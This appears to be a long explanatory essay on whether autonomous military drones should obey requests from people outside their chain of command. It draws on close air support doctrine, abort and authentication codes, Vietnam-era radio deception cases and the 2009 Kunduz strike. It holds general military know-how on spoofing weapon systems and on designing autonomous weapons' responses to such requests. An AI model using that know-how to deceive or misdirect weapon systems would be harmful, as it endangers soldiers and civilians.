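# When autonomous military systems should obey people outside their chain of command

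## Requests from outside the chain of command, and why they arise

An infantry patrol is under fire and has lost contact with its own headquarters. An allied army's armed drone is circling overhead, and the patrol can reach it by radio. The officers with authority over the drone are at the allied army's headquarters, which the patrol cannot call, so the patrol leader asks the drone directly for help.

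A military drone or ground vehicle normally takes instructions only from its commanding unit, which holds authority over the machine and is responsible for its use. An outside requester is a person who asks the machine to act but has no place in the line of superiors above it, such as a patrol leader from another unit or a doctor who calls to say that the building under attack is a hospital. An emergency exception is a rule that lets the machine act on such a request when life is in danger and the normal channels are too slow or broken. Much of the evidence on how these exceptions work comes from human pilots and crews, and only part of it applies to machines.

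### Orders and requests

The chain of command is the line of commanding officers, from superior to subordinate, through which command passes. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates "by virtue of rank or assignment". Because this authority covers only subordinates, the patrol leader may outrank everyone in the drone's unit and still command none of them.

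Control covers less than command but can extend to more organisations. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian doctrine, in which control is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations or of "other organisations not normally under their command". Responsibility and accountability belong to command, so the allied headquarters could let the patrol's battalion steer the drone for an hour and still answer for the drone. The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 doctrine manual, *Command and Control*, also uses "control" to mean feedback, the information that flows back to a commander about what is happening. The patrol can already contribute to control in that sense, since it can see who is shooting and the allied headquarters perhaps cannot.

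A commander's lawful order requires a subordinate to take a particular action. A request states a need, and the recipient may refuse it. American intelligence staffs use both every day. They can directly task reconnaissance units under their own commander's authority, but to use a sensor not assigned to their unit, they have to send a request through the chain of command to whoever manages it.

The patrol's request would normally follow the same route, up its own chain of command, across to the ally, and down to the drone, but the patrol has lost the link to its own chain. Its direct call to the drone is not binding, but it still matters because a request usually carries information (there are wounded here, that building is a school) that may change what the recipient's existing orders, or the law of war, require.

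### What changes when the recipient is a machine

If a crew is flying the drone by remote link, the patrol's call may reach a pilot, who can ask questions, listen for gunfire in the background, look at the ground, check with headquarters, and refuse. A pilot who helps a stranger is not necessarily violating doctrine. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* describes cooperation as taking the initiative to help those nearby accomplish a shared mission.

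Autonomous weapon systems are the harder case. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator (reprinted with commentary in Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). Some are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and end an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

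The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no internationally agreed definition. The American definition may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised the aim as weapons that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

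The directive's definitions also leave the patrol's status unclear. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. If the drone is semi-autonomous and the patrol leader picks the target, the patrol leader might count as an operator for that moment. Elsewhere the directive refers to "trained operators", which suggests otherwise, but the glossary entry does not settle the question.

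The patrol also cannot tell from the ground which kind of drone it is calling. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can run a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Whether a stranger's request reaches a person may therefore depend on how the commanding unit chooses to run the drone.

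When no human will hear the call in time, people have to decide beforehand how the machine will respond. They can write a rule, such as "break off an attack if anyone with a valid code asks", or train the machine's software to weigh such requests roughly as its designers want. An AI model may well be able to question the patrol leader sensibly, but how much weight it gives the answers still depends on training and instructions that other people chose before the flight.

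The difference between a pilot and a machine is one of degree. The U.S. Marine Corps manual treats training as command and control established "before the fact", and its plainest example is immediate-action drills, which troops practise until they are reflexes. Pilots also bring trained reflexes to a stranger's call. But the manual reserves some decisions for skilled, experienced people because those decisions require judgment and intuition. Hepworth and colleagues draw a similar line among the principles of mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the method. Their table lists accepting risk as suitable for machines and mutual trust as unsuitable. It lists initiative as suitable only in some settings, since a machine is more likely to misread its commander's intent and exceed its bounds when the situation is complex. That risk applies to a stranger's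 distress call during a firefight, which is an extremely complex situation.

### What people ask for, and who they are

The most useful distinction is between stop requests and start requests. In a stop request, someone asks the machine to halt or hold back an action, above all an attack. In a start request, someone asks it to begin observing, carrying something, moving or firing. The consequences of a wrong response differ greatly between the two.

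| Request | What the patrol might say | If the machine wrongly complies | If it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Cease fire, those are our own people" | An enemy escapes, or troops who relied on the fire lose it | Friendly soldiers or civilians die |
| Observe | "Look behind the ridge for us" | Another unit loses its lookout, or an enemy learns what the drone can see | The patrol walks into an ambush |
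| Carry or evacuate | "Take our wounded to hospital" | The enemy captures the machine, or another casualty waits | Someone dies of a treatable wound |
| Fire | "Hit the house with the machine gun" | The drone kills people who posed no threat | The enemy overruns the patrol |

A drone can usually resume a paused attack, but nobody can take back a missile once it is fired, which is a good reason to make stopping easier than firing. However, a false request to cease fire can also get people killed, just as a false target can, if the drone's fire is all that keeps an enemy out of a friendly position.

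Within each of the four rows, the requester's identity can vary. A soldier of the same force probably shares codes and call signs with the drone's unit, and the two have a common superior who can settle a dispute. A coalition partner may share neither the codes nor the rules for opening fire, and may not know what the machine can do. In June 2026, Senator Gallego's office published six questions addressed to Secretary Hegseth at the Pentagon, including whether the United States had briefed its allies on the autonomous weapons it was fielding. A partner that has not been briefed may not realize it could make a request.

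Civilians will rarely have an authentication code, but they may be the only people who know who is inside a building. A civilian's plea to stop therefore deserves some hearing, but letting a civilian call in a strike is very hard to justify. An enemy soldier on the radio will claim to be someone else, so every request, even an honest one, raises the possibility of deception.

### The case for an exception, and the case against

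The argument for an exception is that a person can bleed to death in the minutes it takes to get approval, and the officer who can give it may be unreachable. Human forces already make some allowance for this. For instance, some procedures let troops call for air support in an emergency even if they haven't been trained to do so.

A fictional battle in the Marine Corps manual shows the idea working between people. Captain Takashima, who commands a rifle company, has a platoon on his right flank under an inexperienced lieutenant. He is busy with the main fight at a crossroads, so he sends his senior sergeant to check on the platoon. The sergeant reports back that the platoon has helped save the neighbouring company, and that Schuler, that company's commander, has attached it to his own force without asking. Takashima is about to object, but then decides that the platoon is part of Schuler's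 fight and should answer to Schuler alone.

This story is fiction written to teach a doctrine, so it shows what the Marine Corps thought was good practice, not how such episodes usually end. In it, authority moved to the person who could see the fight, and the original commander learned of this afterwards and accepted it. That arrangement could carry over to a machine, but the reasons it went well are harder to transfer. Takashima and Schuler are officers of the same force who know each other, and nobody in the story has reason to doubt who Schuler is.

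Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle is told to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message asking for guidance, but the message fails, so it takes the detour at once and sends a second message to say so. The commander receives that message partway through the detour and approves. The vehicle exceeds its limits in an emergency and gets approval only after it has acted. This differs from a case in which an allied patrol asks a drone to shoot, because the vehicle is serving an aim that its own commander gave it, and it is carrying a casualty rather than firing a weapon.

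Deception is the most obvious objection. The directive that Scharre reprints lists spoofing (faking a signal or an identity) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, alongside jamming and human error. Designers must also guard against interference by "unauthorized parties". Without an exception written in advance, the patrol leader is an unauthorized party too, and there is no basis for the software to treat an honest call differently from a forged one. An enemy who tricks a drone into killing villagers in a host country may gain far more than the waste of one missile, because the deaths could undermine American basing and overflight rights. Another of the questions from Senator Gallego's office was whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine those rights.

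Honest requesters also make mistakes. They misread maps and, when frightened, misjudge distances. They also see only their own fight, and may not know that the drone is guarding a convoy in the next valley, or that its headquarters has held it back because friendly artillery is about to fire through the same airspace. If a second patrol calls a minute later with a different request, two people are directing the drone without knowing about each other. Takashima avoided this kind of divided command by giving up his platoon.

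The U.S. Marine Corps manual requires authority and responsibility to be equal. An exception separates them. The patrol leader influences what the drone does without being accountable for the drone, while the allied commander is accountable for a strike that nobody asked them to approve. Responsibility can be unclear even without outsiders. The Just Security article describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the drones hunt them one by one. If the drones break the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target is responsible. In the patrol's case, the allied commander would not have approved any target.

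These objections are strongest against requests to fire and much weaker against requests to look behind a ridge, so accepting or refusing every kind of request would be a poor rule.

### Four questions for any exception

An exception for outsiders could cover anyone with a radio, or only people who pass authentication, a check that they are who they claim to be. Rescue forces have long had to authenticate strangers, and the Department of Defense dictionary uses the term "bona fides" for the words or visual signals by which people unknown to one another establish that they are genuine. The exception might reasonably cover more people for requests to stop an action than for requests to start one.

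An emergency requires both danger to life and a channel that is broken or too slow. The drone may have no evidence of the danger beyond the patrol's report, but it can test the channel itself, and its own link may work even when the patrol's is broken. If the drone can still reach the allied headquarters, it can pass the request on, and the exception is needed only if the reply would come too late.

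A notification is a report to the commanding unit that a request has come in and that the machine has accepted or refused it. Its timing determines whether an override, a human command that replaces or cancels what the machine would otherwise do, is still possible. Takashima heard after the event, and the commander of the ground vehicle heard halfway through. A report that arrives after the missile has landed can help an investigator, but it is too late to protect the people in the house.

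In the patrol's case, the people who might be responsible for the result include the patrol leader who asked, the allied commander who sent the drone out with an exception in its software, and the people who wrote and tested that exception. If the drone had no exception and the patrol died, whoever chose that rule might also be responsible.

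## How untrained troops can call for air support in an emergency

US forces have a written procedure for helping ground troops who have no one trained to direct an air attack. This is an exception to the normal rules, but it would only partly help a patrol that has lost contact with its headquarters.

### What a JTAC does

Close air support is air attack near friendly troops, coordinated in detail with their fire and movement. The coordination is difficult because pilots and troops see different things. An aircraft at medium altitude can release a bomb more than four nautical miles from its target, while the troops who asked for it may be a few hundred metres from where it lands.

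A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is a person certified to direct attacking aircraft and clear them to release weapons. Master Sergeant Tyler Herlihy, a JTAC instructor quoted by the Department of War at an exercise in April 2026, called JTACs "the liaison between the ground force commander and the aircrew". Brady (2021), who commanded a squadron of A-10 attack aircraft at the time, describes them in *Less Is More* as the ground commander's direct representatives. They turn the commander's intent into a "nine-line", a standard briefing that includes the target's position, elevation and description and the location of the nearest friendly troops. The pilots then choose their own tactics within whatever restrictions the JTAC sets. Brady complains that some JTACs specify too much, down to which aircraft attacks first and how long the second waits. An untrained soldier is more likely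 to give the pilots too little detail.

Qualifying as a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is demanding. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training and certification. NATO's manual, *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), does not count forward observers as qualified, even though they are trained to call for and adjust supporting fire. Troops without JTAC training therefore range from experienced artillery observers to cooks with no training in directing fire.

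An example in the American manual on close air support shows how much pilots normally leave to the JTAC. The crew of an F/A-18F, scouting around a base that expects an attack, spots a mortar firing and works out its coordinates. The crew can see people still firing the mortar but does not attack. They give the coordinates to the JTAC, who plots them, makes sure the strike will not conflict with other friendly fire, obtains approval, and reads the coordinates back as part of the nine-line. The JTAC also requires the crew to attack from west to east. When the pilot reports starting the run, the JTAC permits release by saying "cleared hot".

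JTACs clear each attack separately under Type 1 and Type 2 control, but under Type 3, pilots may attack repeatedly while a single clearance remains in effect.

### The procedure when there is no JTAC

Pilots call this emergency close air support. According to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, the term means support without a qualified joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), though many people take it to mean urgent or unscheduled support. The unit may never have had a JTAC, or the JTAC may be wounded. A company close to being overrun is not asking for emergency close air support if its JTAC is still on the radio.

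The steps described here come from the 2014 edition of the American manual, Joint Publication 3-09.3, *Close Air Support*. The Joint Staff published another edition in 2019, which Brady called the most current in 2021. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, still lists the publication but gives no edition date, and only people with a military access card can read its text. Brady traces several changes between editions but reports none to the emergency procedure or the rules on aborting. Brady was writing about briefings and had little reason to cover either, so the emergency steps may have changed since 2014.

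In the 2014 edition, the requester must first alert their own command element that no joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is available. The manoeuvre commander, who leads the ground force in the fight, then has to consider the higher risk of hitting friendly troops and civilians. If the commander refuses, the requester has no alternative route. If the commander accepts the risk, the request goes to the agency that controls close air support aircraft, such as an air support operations centre. The agency then knows that its aircrew will be working with someone who is not a JTAC.

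The aircrew take on much of the detailed coordination that a JTAC would normally do. They should try to draw six things out of the person on the radio:

- the target's elevation
- its location, as a grid reference or as a direction and distance from a landmark
- a description good enough to identify it
- any way of marking it, such as smoke, a laser or the troops' own gunfire
- the direction and distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops
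- any restrictions needed for safety, for instance because civilians are nearby.

The crew must then talk with the soldier to confirm that they mean the same target, allowing for the soldier's lack of training. If the soldier suggests no restrictions, the crew should be ready to set their own, including the direction of the attack run. Meanwhile, they must promptly try to bring in a JTAC or a pilot qualified to do a JTAC's job from the air.

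Pilots who flew in Afghanistan described the same work in *Pilots provide emergency close air support* (Martinez, 2008). Captain Jeff Sliwoski, who flew A-10s, said such missions were very rare but that crews trained for them before deploying. They first found out which other aircraft were nearby and arranged clear airspace. Then they talked at length with the soldier on the ground, and could take longer over it if nobody was shooting at the troops yet. Other aircraft could help supply missing details, since pilots found it easier to talk to each other than to the ground. The nearest aircraft got the job, whether or not it carried a suitable weapon. Sometimes its presence alone was enough to make the enemy stop shooting, which Lieutenant Colonel Dave Trimble, the squadron's commander, said was rewarding in itself.

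Sliwoski also said that in these missions the pilot assumes "all the responsibility and risk" of using weapons. This is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which the manoeuvre commander accepts the risk before the request goes forward. Sliwoski was talking to the wing's own public affairs writer, and was probably describing how the job feels without a JTAC to share it. More plausibly, the commander is responsible for requesting support without a JTAC, and the pilot for deciding to release the bomb.

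The procedure lets troops call for air support without a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), but it still relies on a working channel to the requester's commander. The requester's superiors and the agency that controls the aircraft must both be notified before the attack, so a patrol that has lost contact with its headquarters cannot complete the first step. The manual has no instruction for that case. Aircrew are supposed to help troops without a JTAC as much as they can, and a pilot with a working radio could alert the patrol's headquarters. If nobody there answers, no one has accepted the risk, and the pilot has to decide whether to attack without the required approval.

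The steps also don't include a separate test of whether the danger is real. Checking that depends on the commander and on the pilot's questions. An ally's mistaken claim of an emergency contributed to the 2009 Kunduz air strike.

### Why anyone may call an abort

The rules for stopping an attack are much looser. When a pilot reports starting an attack run, everyone else on the frequency should keep quiet until the JTAC clears the attack or aborts it, except that anyone can, and should, call an abort whenever they think it necessary. This rule comes from guidance on radio discipline, so "anyone" most naturally means anyone on the frequency. A doctor in a hospital under attack would not usually have a radio tuned to it.

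A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) must abort an attack if friendly troops seem to be in danger. In an emergency without a JTAC, the aircrew should tell the people on the ground to say "abort" if anything unsafe develops, so a soldier who is not qualified to clear an attack can still stop one.

Letting untrained troops abort an attack makes sense because a safe attack depends on many facts being right, and a person needs to notice only one error to know it should stop. A private who cannot read a grid reference can still see that the jet is pointing at the wrong hill. An abort also ends only that pass, and the aircraft can return once it has a new clearance.

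A rough calculation shows how much more certain a pilot should be before obeying a request to fire than before obeying an abort. If ignoring a genuine abort would do ten times as much harm as obeying a false one, the pilot should obey if there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the call is genuine. If obeying a false request to fire would do ten times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the pilot should fire only if the chance that the request is genuine is more than 10 in 11. The figure of ten is only an illustration, and the thresholds change with it. If obeying a false abort would do as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the pilot should obey only if the call is more likely than not to be genuine.

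### How an abort code works

Pilots and JTACs can also agree on a code that shows an abort call is genuine. In the manual's example, the JTAC's call sign is NAIL 11 and the aircraft are SPIKE 41. When SPIKE 41 checks in, its leader transmits the letters BRT as a challenge. NAIL 11 looks them up in an authentication document, finds that the reply is D, and writes it down without saying it on the radio. Later, to stop an attack, NAIL 11 calls "abort Delta" three times, and SPIKE 41 breaks off the pass.

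An enemy who recorded the check-in would have heard BRT but not D. Without the document, they would have about a 4% chance of guessing D in one try if all 26 letters were equally likely. But the first genuine abort reveals the letter, so if the enemy may be listening, the JTAC and the pilots then have to set up a new code. A JTAC controlling several flights may choose one code for all of them. This is simpler to manage, but an enemy who learned the letter could stop every aircraft.

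If a flight has not agreed on an abort code, saying "abort" three times is enough to call off the attack. It is harder to decide what to do when the pilots have agreed on "Delta" and a stranger shouts only "abort". Anyone may call an abort, which suggests the pilots should break off, but the code exists so that they can ignore impostors. A pilot can turn away and ask who is calling.

### When a false abort costs lives

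A false stop request can do harm, as a case from the Vietnam War shows. In September 1967 the US command there issued *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64*, which collected cases of enemy soldiers posing as friendly ones on the radio and telephone. In one case, on 26 March 1967, a convoy in Ninh Thuan asked for an air strike on a suspected Viet Cong position. Someone broke in on the frequency, falsely claimed to be the local district chief, and said there were friendly troops in the area. Nobody asked the caller to authenticate. The strike was cancelled, and the enemy ambushed the convoy.

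False requests to start or move fire were dangerous too. Near Di Linh in February 1967, an American adviser asked for artillery support and was then wounded and could not use the radio. A second caller, pretending to be from the same team, asked for the guns to shift to new coordinates. The team's senior adviser happened to overhear, checked the coordinates, and found that they were the team's own position.

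*Working Against the Tide*, a declassified official history from 1970, reports that an Army security unit listed 73 known attempts to deceive US Army units in this way between January 1964 and July 1967. At least 23 of them partly succeeded, and six times the deception diverted friendly fire onto friendly positions. The history also mentions false cease-fire orders, but it does not count them or compare them with the number of genuine ones. A pilot would need that comparison to judge how likely a given call is to be genuine. Radio security has improved since the 1960s, but this helps less with outside requesters, who are the least likely to hold the right codes.

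The 1967 document called authentication by far the most effective measure against such deception. But a check takes time, and honest callers may not be able to pass it. In Iowa PBS's *Iowa Veteran Describes Tactics of the Enemy During the Vietnam War* (2015), a veteran named Lewis remembers American artillery bursting directly overhead. A captain radioed the nearest artillery group, shouting that they were friendly and to stop, and the firing stopped "just like that". This is one man's memory from decades later, but it shows the danger of making every caller authenticate first.

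A pilot on an attack run has seconds to check a caller, but Lieutenant Colonel John Henchman had far longer in January 1968. According to *Working Against the Tide*, a man with an apparently Australian accent came onto Henchman's battalion radio net and claimed to be from an Australian unit about 23 metres away. The caller could not authenticate, which might have had an innocent explanation, but the distance was implausible and Henchman learned through another channel that there were no Australian units in the province. He had artillery fired at the places the caller might be transmitting from, and kept the guns firing when the man asked for them to stop firing on "friendly forces". The exchange lasted nearly ten hours in all.

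A pilot can partly address this problem by breaking off the attack first and then checking whether the request is genuine. In the Ninh Thuan case, the damage came from cancelling the strike altogether. If the pilots had stayed overhead while someone challenged the supposed district chief, the enemy would probably have gained a few minutes at most.

That approach works less well in the situations that lead to emergency close air support. The enemy may need only a few more minutes to overrun the troops, and air defences or a shortage of fuel may prevent the aircraft from making a second pass. An enemy could also call "abort" on every run. Pilots could reasonably obey the first unidentified call and demand a code or other proof before obeying another, but they might then ignore an honest second caller.

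### What a machine could do

Software could do parts of every step, though some parts are much easier to hand over than others.

| Step | What software could do | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the requester's commander | Relay the message and record when it arrived | Accepting or refusing the risk |
| Bring in a JTAC | Call for one on every available channel | Directing and clearing the attack |
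| Collect the six facts | Ask for what is missing and check elevations against a map | Judging whether a frightened soldier has them right |
| Agree on the target | Compare the description with camera images | Deciding that the match is good enough to fire |
| Set restrictions | Work out an attack direction that keeps bombs away from friendly troops | Weighing uncertain reports of civilians |
| Abort | Recognise the word or code and turn away at once | Deciding whether to attack again |

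Relaying the alert would especially help the lost patrol. A drone with a working link could contact the patrol's headquarters while looking for a JTAC, without firing. It could also fly where the enemy can see it, which may be enough to stop the shooting, as Trimble's pilots found.

Software could do some checks better than a tired pilot. If a drone had the positions of friendly units, it could reject coordinates that matched one of them. This would have caught the false request at Di Linh without anyone needing to overhear it. The positions would have to be current, though, and a patrol that has lost contact may not be where its headquarters last recorded it.

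Agreeing on the target is harder to automate. A machine may be able to hold the conversation well, asking the soldier what stands to the left of the house or what colour its gate is. But the manual requires only "sufficient dialogue", with no set number of questions, and pilots judge when they have heard enough. The designers of a machine that decides alone would have to set that point in advance, without knowing how desperate the soldier will be or who else will be in the street.

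Pilots and commanders also have some freedom to depart from the steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". A written procedure can therefore leave gaps for people to fill sensibly, such as what to do when the patrol's headquarters doesn't answer. Engineers who turn the procedure into software must fill those gaps themselves or have the machine refuse the request.

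In the American procedure, the requester's commander accepts the risk, and the pilot separately decides whether to release the weapon. If no pilot is flying the drone, the requester's commander can still accept the risk of asking but has no authority over the drone. Someone in the drone's commanding unit would have to take responsibility for the pilot's decision, either by making it when the call comes in or by approving the conditions for firing before the drone takes off.

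## The 2009 Kunduz air strike: an ally declares an emergency

In the early hours of 4 September 2009, two American F-15s bombed two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, because a German colonel asked them to. The bombs killed insurgents and villagers, including two brothers aged twelve and eight. The colonel had obtained the aircraft by declaring "troops in contact", although nobody was fighting his troops. He had a qualified JTAC, so the emergency procedure for untrained troops did not apply, but the aircraft still came because he claimed there was an emergency.

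Colonel Georg Klein commanded the German base at Kunduz, which belonged to ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. He did not command the F-15s and had to ask ISAF headquarters for them. But once they were overhead, his job included approving their use of weapons, so he had more authority than a stranded patrol leader would have.

### The night of the strike

The brothers' father, Abdul Hanan, later sued Germany, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what happened. On 3 September insurgents hijacked the tankers, killed one of the two drivers, and got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River about seven kilometres from the base. They had people from nearby villages siphon off fuel to free the trucks. At around 8 p.m. an informant told the Germans about the hijacking.

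A B-1 bomber found the tankers at about 12.15 a.m. and sent video to a command post at the base. Klein later testified that his staff asked whether he wanted the bomber to attack. He refused because he didn't know enough yet, and he called the crew's suggestion of eight 500-pound bombs absurd. The bomber left at 12.48 a.m., low on fuel.

Klein wanted another aircraft so that he could keep watching. His JTAC, Staff Sergeant W., contacted ISAF headquarters and learned that Klein could have one only if the Germans declared "troops in contact". Klein did so at about 1 a.m., and two F-15s arrived about ten minutes later. The pilots discussed bomb sizes with the command post and suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. Klein turned that down and ordered the strike. Two 500-pound bombs hit the sandbank at 1.49 a.m.

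### What Klein meant by "troops in contact"

Klein explained the declaration to a parliamentary inquiry five months later. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2010), a transcript with some passages removed, records his testimony. He understood "troops in contact" to cover four situations, including a firefight and an imminent threat, and he had relied on the imminent threat. He said he had never claimed that his soldiers were at the river, and that aircrews knew commanders often called for aircraft this way to get a better view. He admitted that others might say he had interpreted the rule broadly.

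NATO classified its investigation, so outsiders know it mostly through the press. The Local's *Bundeswehr* (2009) reports that General Wolfgang Schneiderhan, the head of the German armed forces, said the results gave him no reason to doubt that the soldiers had acted correctly. But another story in The Local, citing the newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau, said the investigators found that the JTAC had knowingly misled the air controllers by telling them troops were in "immediate danger".

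The World Socialist Web Site (2009), a partisan outlet drawing on press reports, wrote that the pilots asked twice whether German forces had been in contact with the enemy, and that the Germans falsely said yes both times. Klein testified that, as far as he knew, nobody had told the pilots that German troops were at the river or under fire.

Even the claim of an imminent threat was weak. Klein's intelligence officer had told him that the insurgents planned to take the tankers west across the river, away from the base, and use them in later attacks. When Paul Schäfer, a Left Party member of the inquiry, suggested that this did not necessarily mean an immediate threat to the camp, Klein agreed that it was one option. The trucks might have become a danger to the base within the hour, but they were still stuck.

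The declaration got Klein aircraft within minutes, when a planned request would have needed notice and might have failed. It also helped to justify a strike, since ISAF's rules allowed one only if troops were under fire or immediately threatened, according to The Local. Klein said he had asked for the aircraft so he could see what was happening, but he did not have to make a second, stronger claim before using them to bomb. At the inquiry, Ernst-Reinhard Beck, a Christian Democrat sympathetic to Klein, described the phrase as the "open sesame" for fast air support.

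### One informant and a video

Klein's information about the people on the sandbank came from one informant, through an interpreter and then a captain. These conversations took place outside the command post, and Klein knew neither the informant nor the interpreter. The captain checked at least seven times and each time heard that only insurgents were present. Hellmut Königshaus, a Free Democrat on the inquiry, compared this chain to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed on.

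Klein replied that he had two sources, the informant and the video, and that they matched almost perfectly. The match showed that the informant was right about the trucks and the movements around them, but not who the people were, because fighters and villagers wore the same clothes. Asking the informant seven times would show whether the situation had changed, but would do little to show whether he was mistaken or lying.

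Klein had other reasons to expect only insurgents. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and the area was an insurgent stronghold. It was also after midnight during Ramadan, when Klein believed ordinary people stayed at home. Hanan's lawyers argued that many civilians were outdoors that night because it was Ramadan, but a German court found that they had not offered suitable evidence. The UN mission in Afghanistan concluded that the presence of many civilians "should have been apparent".

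### Klein's reasons

Klein had reason to worry about the tankers. Ten days earlier, by his account, attackers had used a tanker in a bombing that killed 39 people in Kandahar. He had also received warnings of attacks on German bases, and an ambush had wounded three of his soldiers the previous day. Two of his companies were hours away, which left him at most one to send. He expected that sending it would lead to fighting among houses in the dark that would kill both soldiers and villagers.

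He also thought the sandbank was the safest place to attack. If the trucks got free, they would soon be in a built-up area where he could not bomb them, and ISAF might recall the F-15s at any moment. He had shown restraint in April, when insurgents were firing on his troops. The aircraft he called in then flew low and dropped flares but did not attack, because nobody could clearly identify the enemy and civilians were at risk.

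Klein refused a low pass in September because aircraft had been circling audibly for about two hours. He had seen people leave the sandbank and come back, and concluded that the insurgents were not taking the aircraft seriously. This is reasonable, but a jet flying low overhead is a much clearer warning than a distant engine. The German federal prosecutor later said that a warning might also have let the Taliban fighters escape. That is a reason not to give a warning only if killing them was part of the strike's purpose. Klein testified that he had expected the strike to deal the insurgents a heavy blow, and the Social Democrats' (SPD) parliamentary group concluded that the operation was offensive rather than a defence of the camp.

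He consulted neither his superior, Brigadier General Vollmer, nor a legal adviser. He told the inquiry that nobody had a better picture of the situation than he did, and that he had been trained to act first and report afterwards.

### How many people died

Nobody has established how many people the strike killed. The fire burned many bodies beyond recognition, and none were left on the sandbank when a German team arrived just after midday. Local religious customs ruled out exhumations. The first two figures below come from Klein's testimony, and the European Court of Human Rights collected the others.

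| Who gave the figure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Klein's JTAC, that night | 56 dead | About 70 people on the video, with an assumed loss rate of 80% |
| The informant, about 2 a.m. | About 70 dead, no civilians | His report to the Germans |
| Afghan presidential commission | 99 dead, 30 of them civilians | Witness interviews and other evidence |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | 109 dead on its list; 74 civilians killed according to its annual report | Personal details of possible victims and its own investigation |
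| German federal prosecutor | About 50 dead or injured, with far more Taliban than civilians | The video and earlier reports |
| German parliamentary inquiry | 14 to 142 dead, including 14 to 113 civilians | The range in the reports it reviewed |

Germany paid $5,000 per person to the families of 91 people killed and to 11 injured people, without admitting a legal duty to do so.

The JTAC's figure was calculated by multiplication, but Klein's superiors received it as a casualty count. When a machine notifies people of a strike's results, it should distinguish what it detected from what it calculated.

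### What the courts and parliament decided

The federal prosecutor closed the criminal case against Klein and his JTAC in April 2010. He believed that Klein had expected to hit only insurgents. He added that even if Klein should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, those deaths would not have been out of proportion to the military advantage. He considered any breach of ISAF's rules irrelevant, because those rules protected civilians more than international law required.

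The parliamentary inquiry was more critical, concluding in 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes, partly violated ISAF's rules, and should not have ordered the strike. It also found his decision understandable, since he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. In *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*, the Left Party's parliamentary group went further and argued that the strike broke international law. The defence minister had already changed his mind by then. The Humanistische Union's *Zwei Bomben zuviel* recounts that he came to call the strike militarily inappropriate but still said Klein had acted in good faith.

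In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim for compensation. It upheld the finding that Klein could not have foreseen that civilians would be present and had taken all feasible precautions. Hanan's case in Strasbourg also failed. The judges held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the press release reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). But as Chantal Meloni, who advised Hanan, explains in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* (2021), that case was about whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly. The court did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

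### What a machine could have checked

Authentication would not have prevented this strike, because Klein was a real allied commander and his JTAC was certified to direct aircraft. If an armed drone had been sent instead of the F-15s, it would have needed to check whether the emergency was real.

An autonomous system could have checked some of the facts. If it had current positions for friendly units, it could have established that the nearest German troops were in their camp, five to eight kilometres away depending on the account. Its cameras could have shown that the trucks were not moving and that nobody was visibly shooting. These facts would have ruled out a firefight, but not an imminent threat.

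The drone could also have estimated how much warning the base would get. At 30 kilometres an hour, a freed tanker would need about 14 minutes to cover seven kilometres. Klein would have objected that he couldn't bomb it once it was among houses, and that he might lose the aircraft before then. He testified that he did not know how long he would have the F-15s. The drone could have helped with this by reporting its remaining fuel and asking its own headquarters how long it could stay.

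Checking who the people were is much harder. Software might be able to pick out a child by height, at least from a lower altitude. Even one detection could have mattered, because Klein said he would not have ordered the strike if he had thought children might be there. But failing to detect a child at night, in a moving crowd, would not show that no children were present.

On the call, staff at ISAF headquarters told the JTAC which declaration would get him an aircraft, and they received that declaration within minutes. A machine that explains exactly why it is refusing a request could similarly prompt an honest but worried officer to stretch the facts. Before explaining a refusal, it would do better to ask where the nearest friendly troops are, whether anyone is shooting at them, and how the caller knows.

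It is unclear how hard the pilots pressed their doubts. They proposed the low pass, but they also recommended heavier bombs than Klein wanted, and they dropped the ones he chose. Klein said their doubts never reached him. He was often out of the room, he found the radio jargon hard to follow, and he remembered the JTAC raising the low pass only once, at about 1.40 a.m. A drone could have displayed its questions in plain German on the command post's screen and required Klein himself to answer them.

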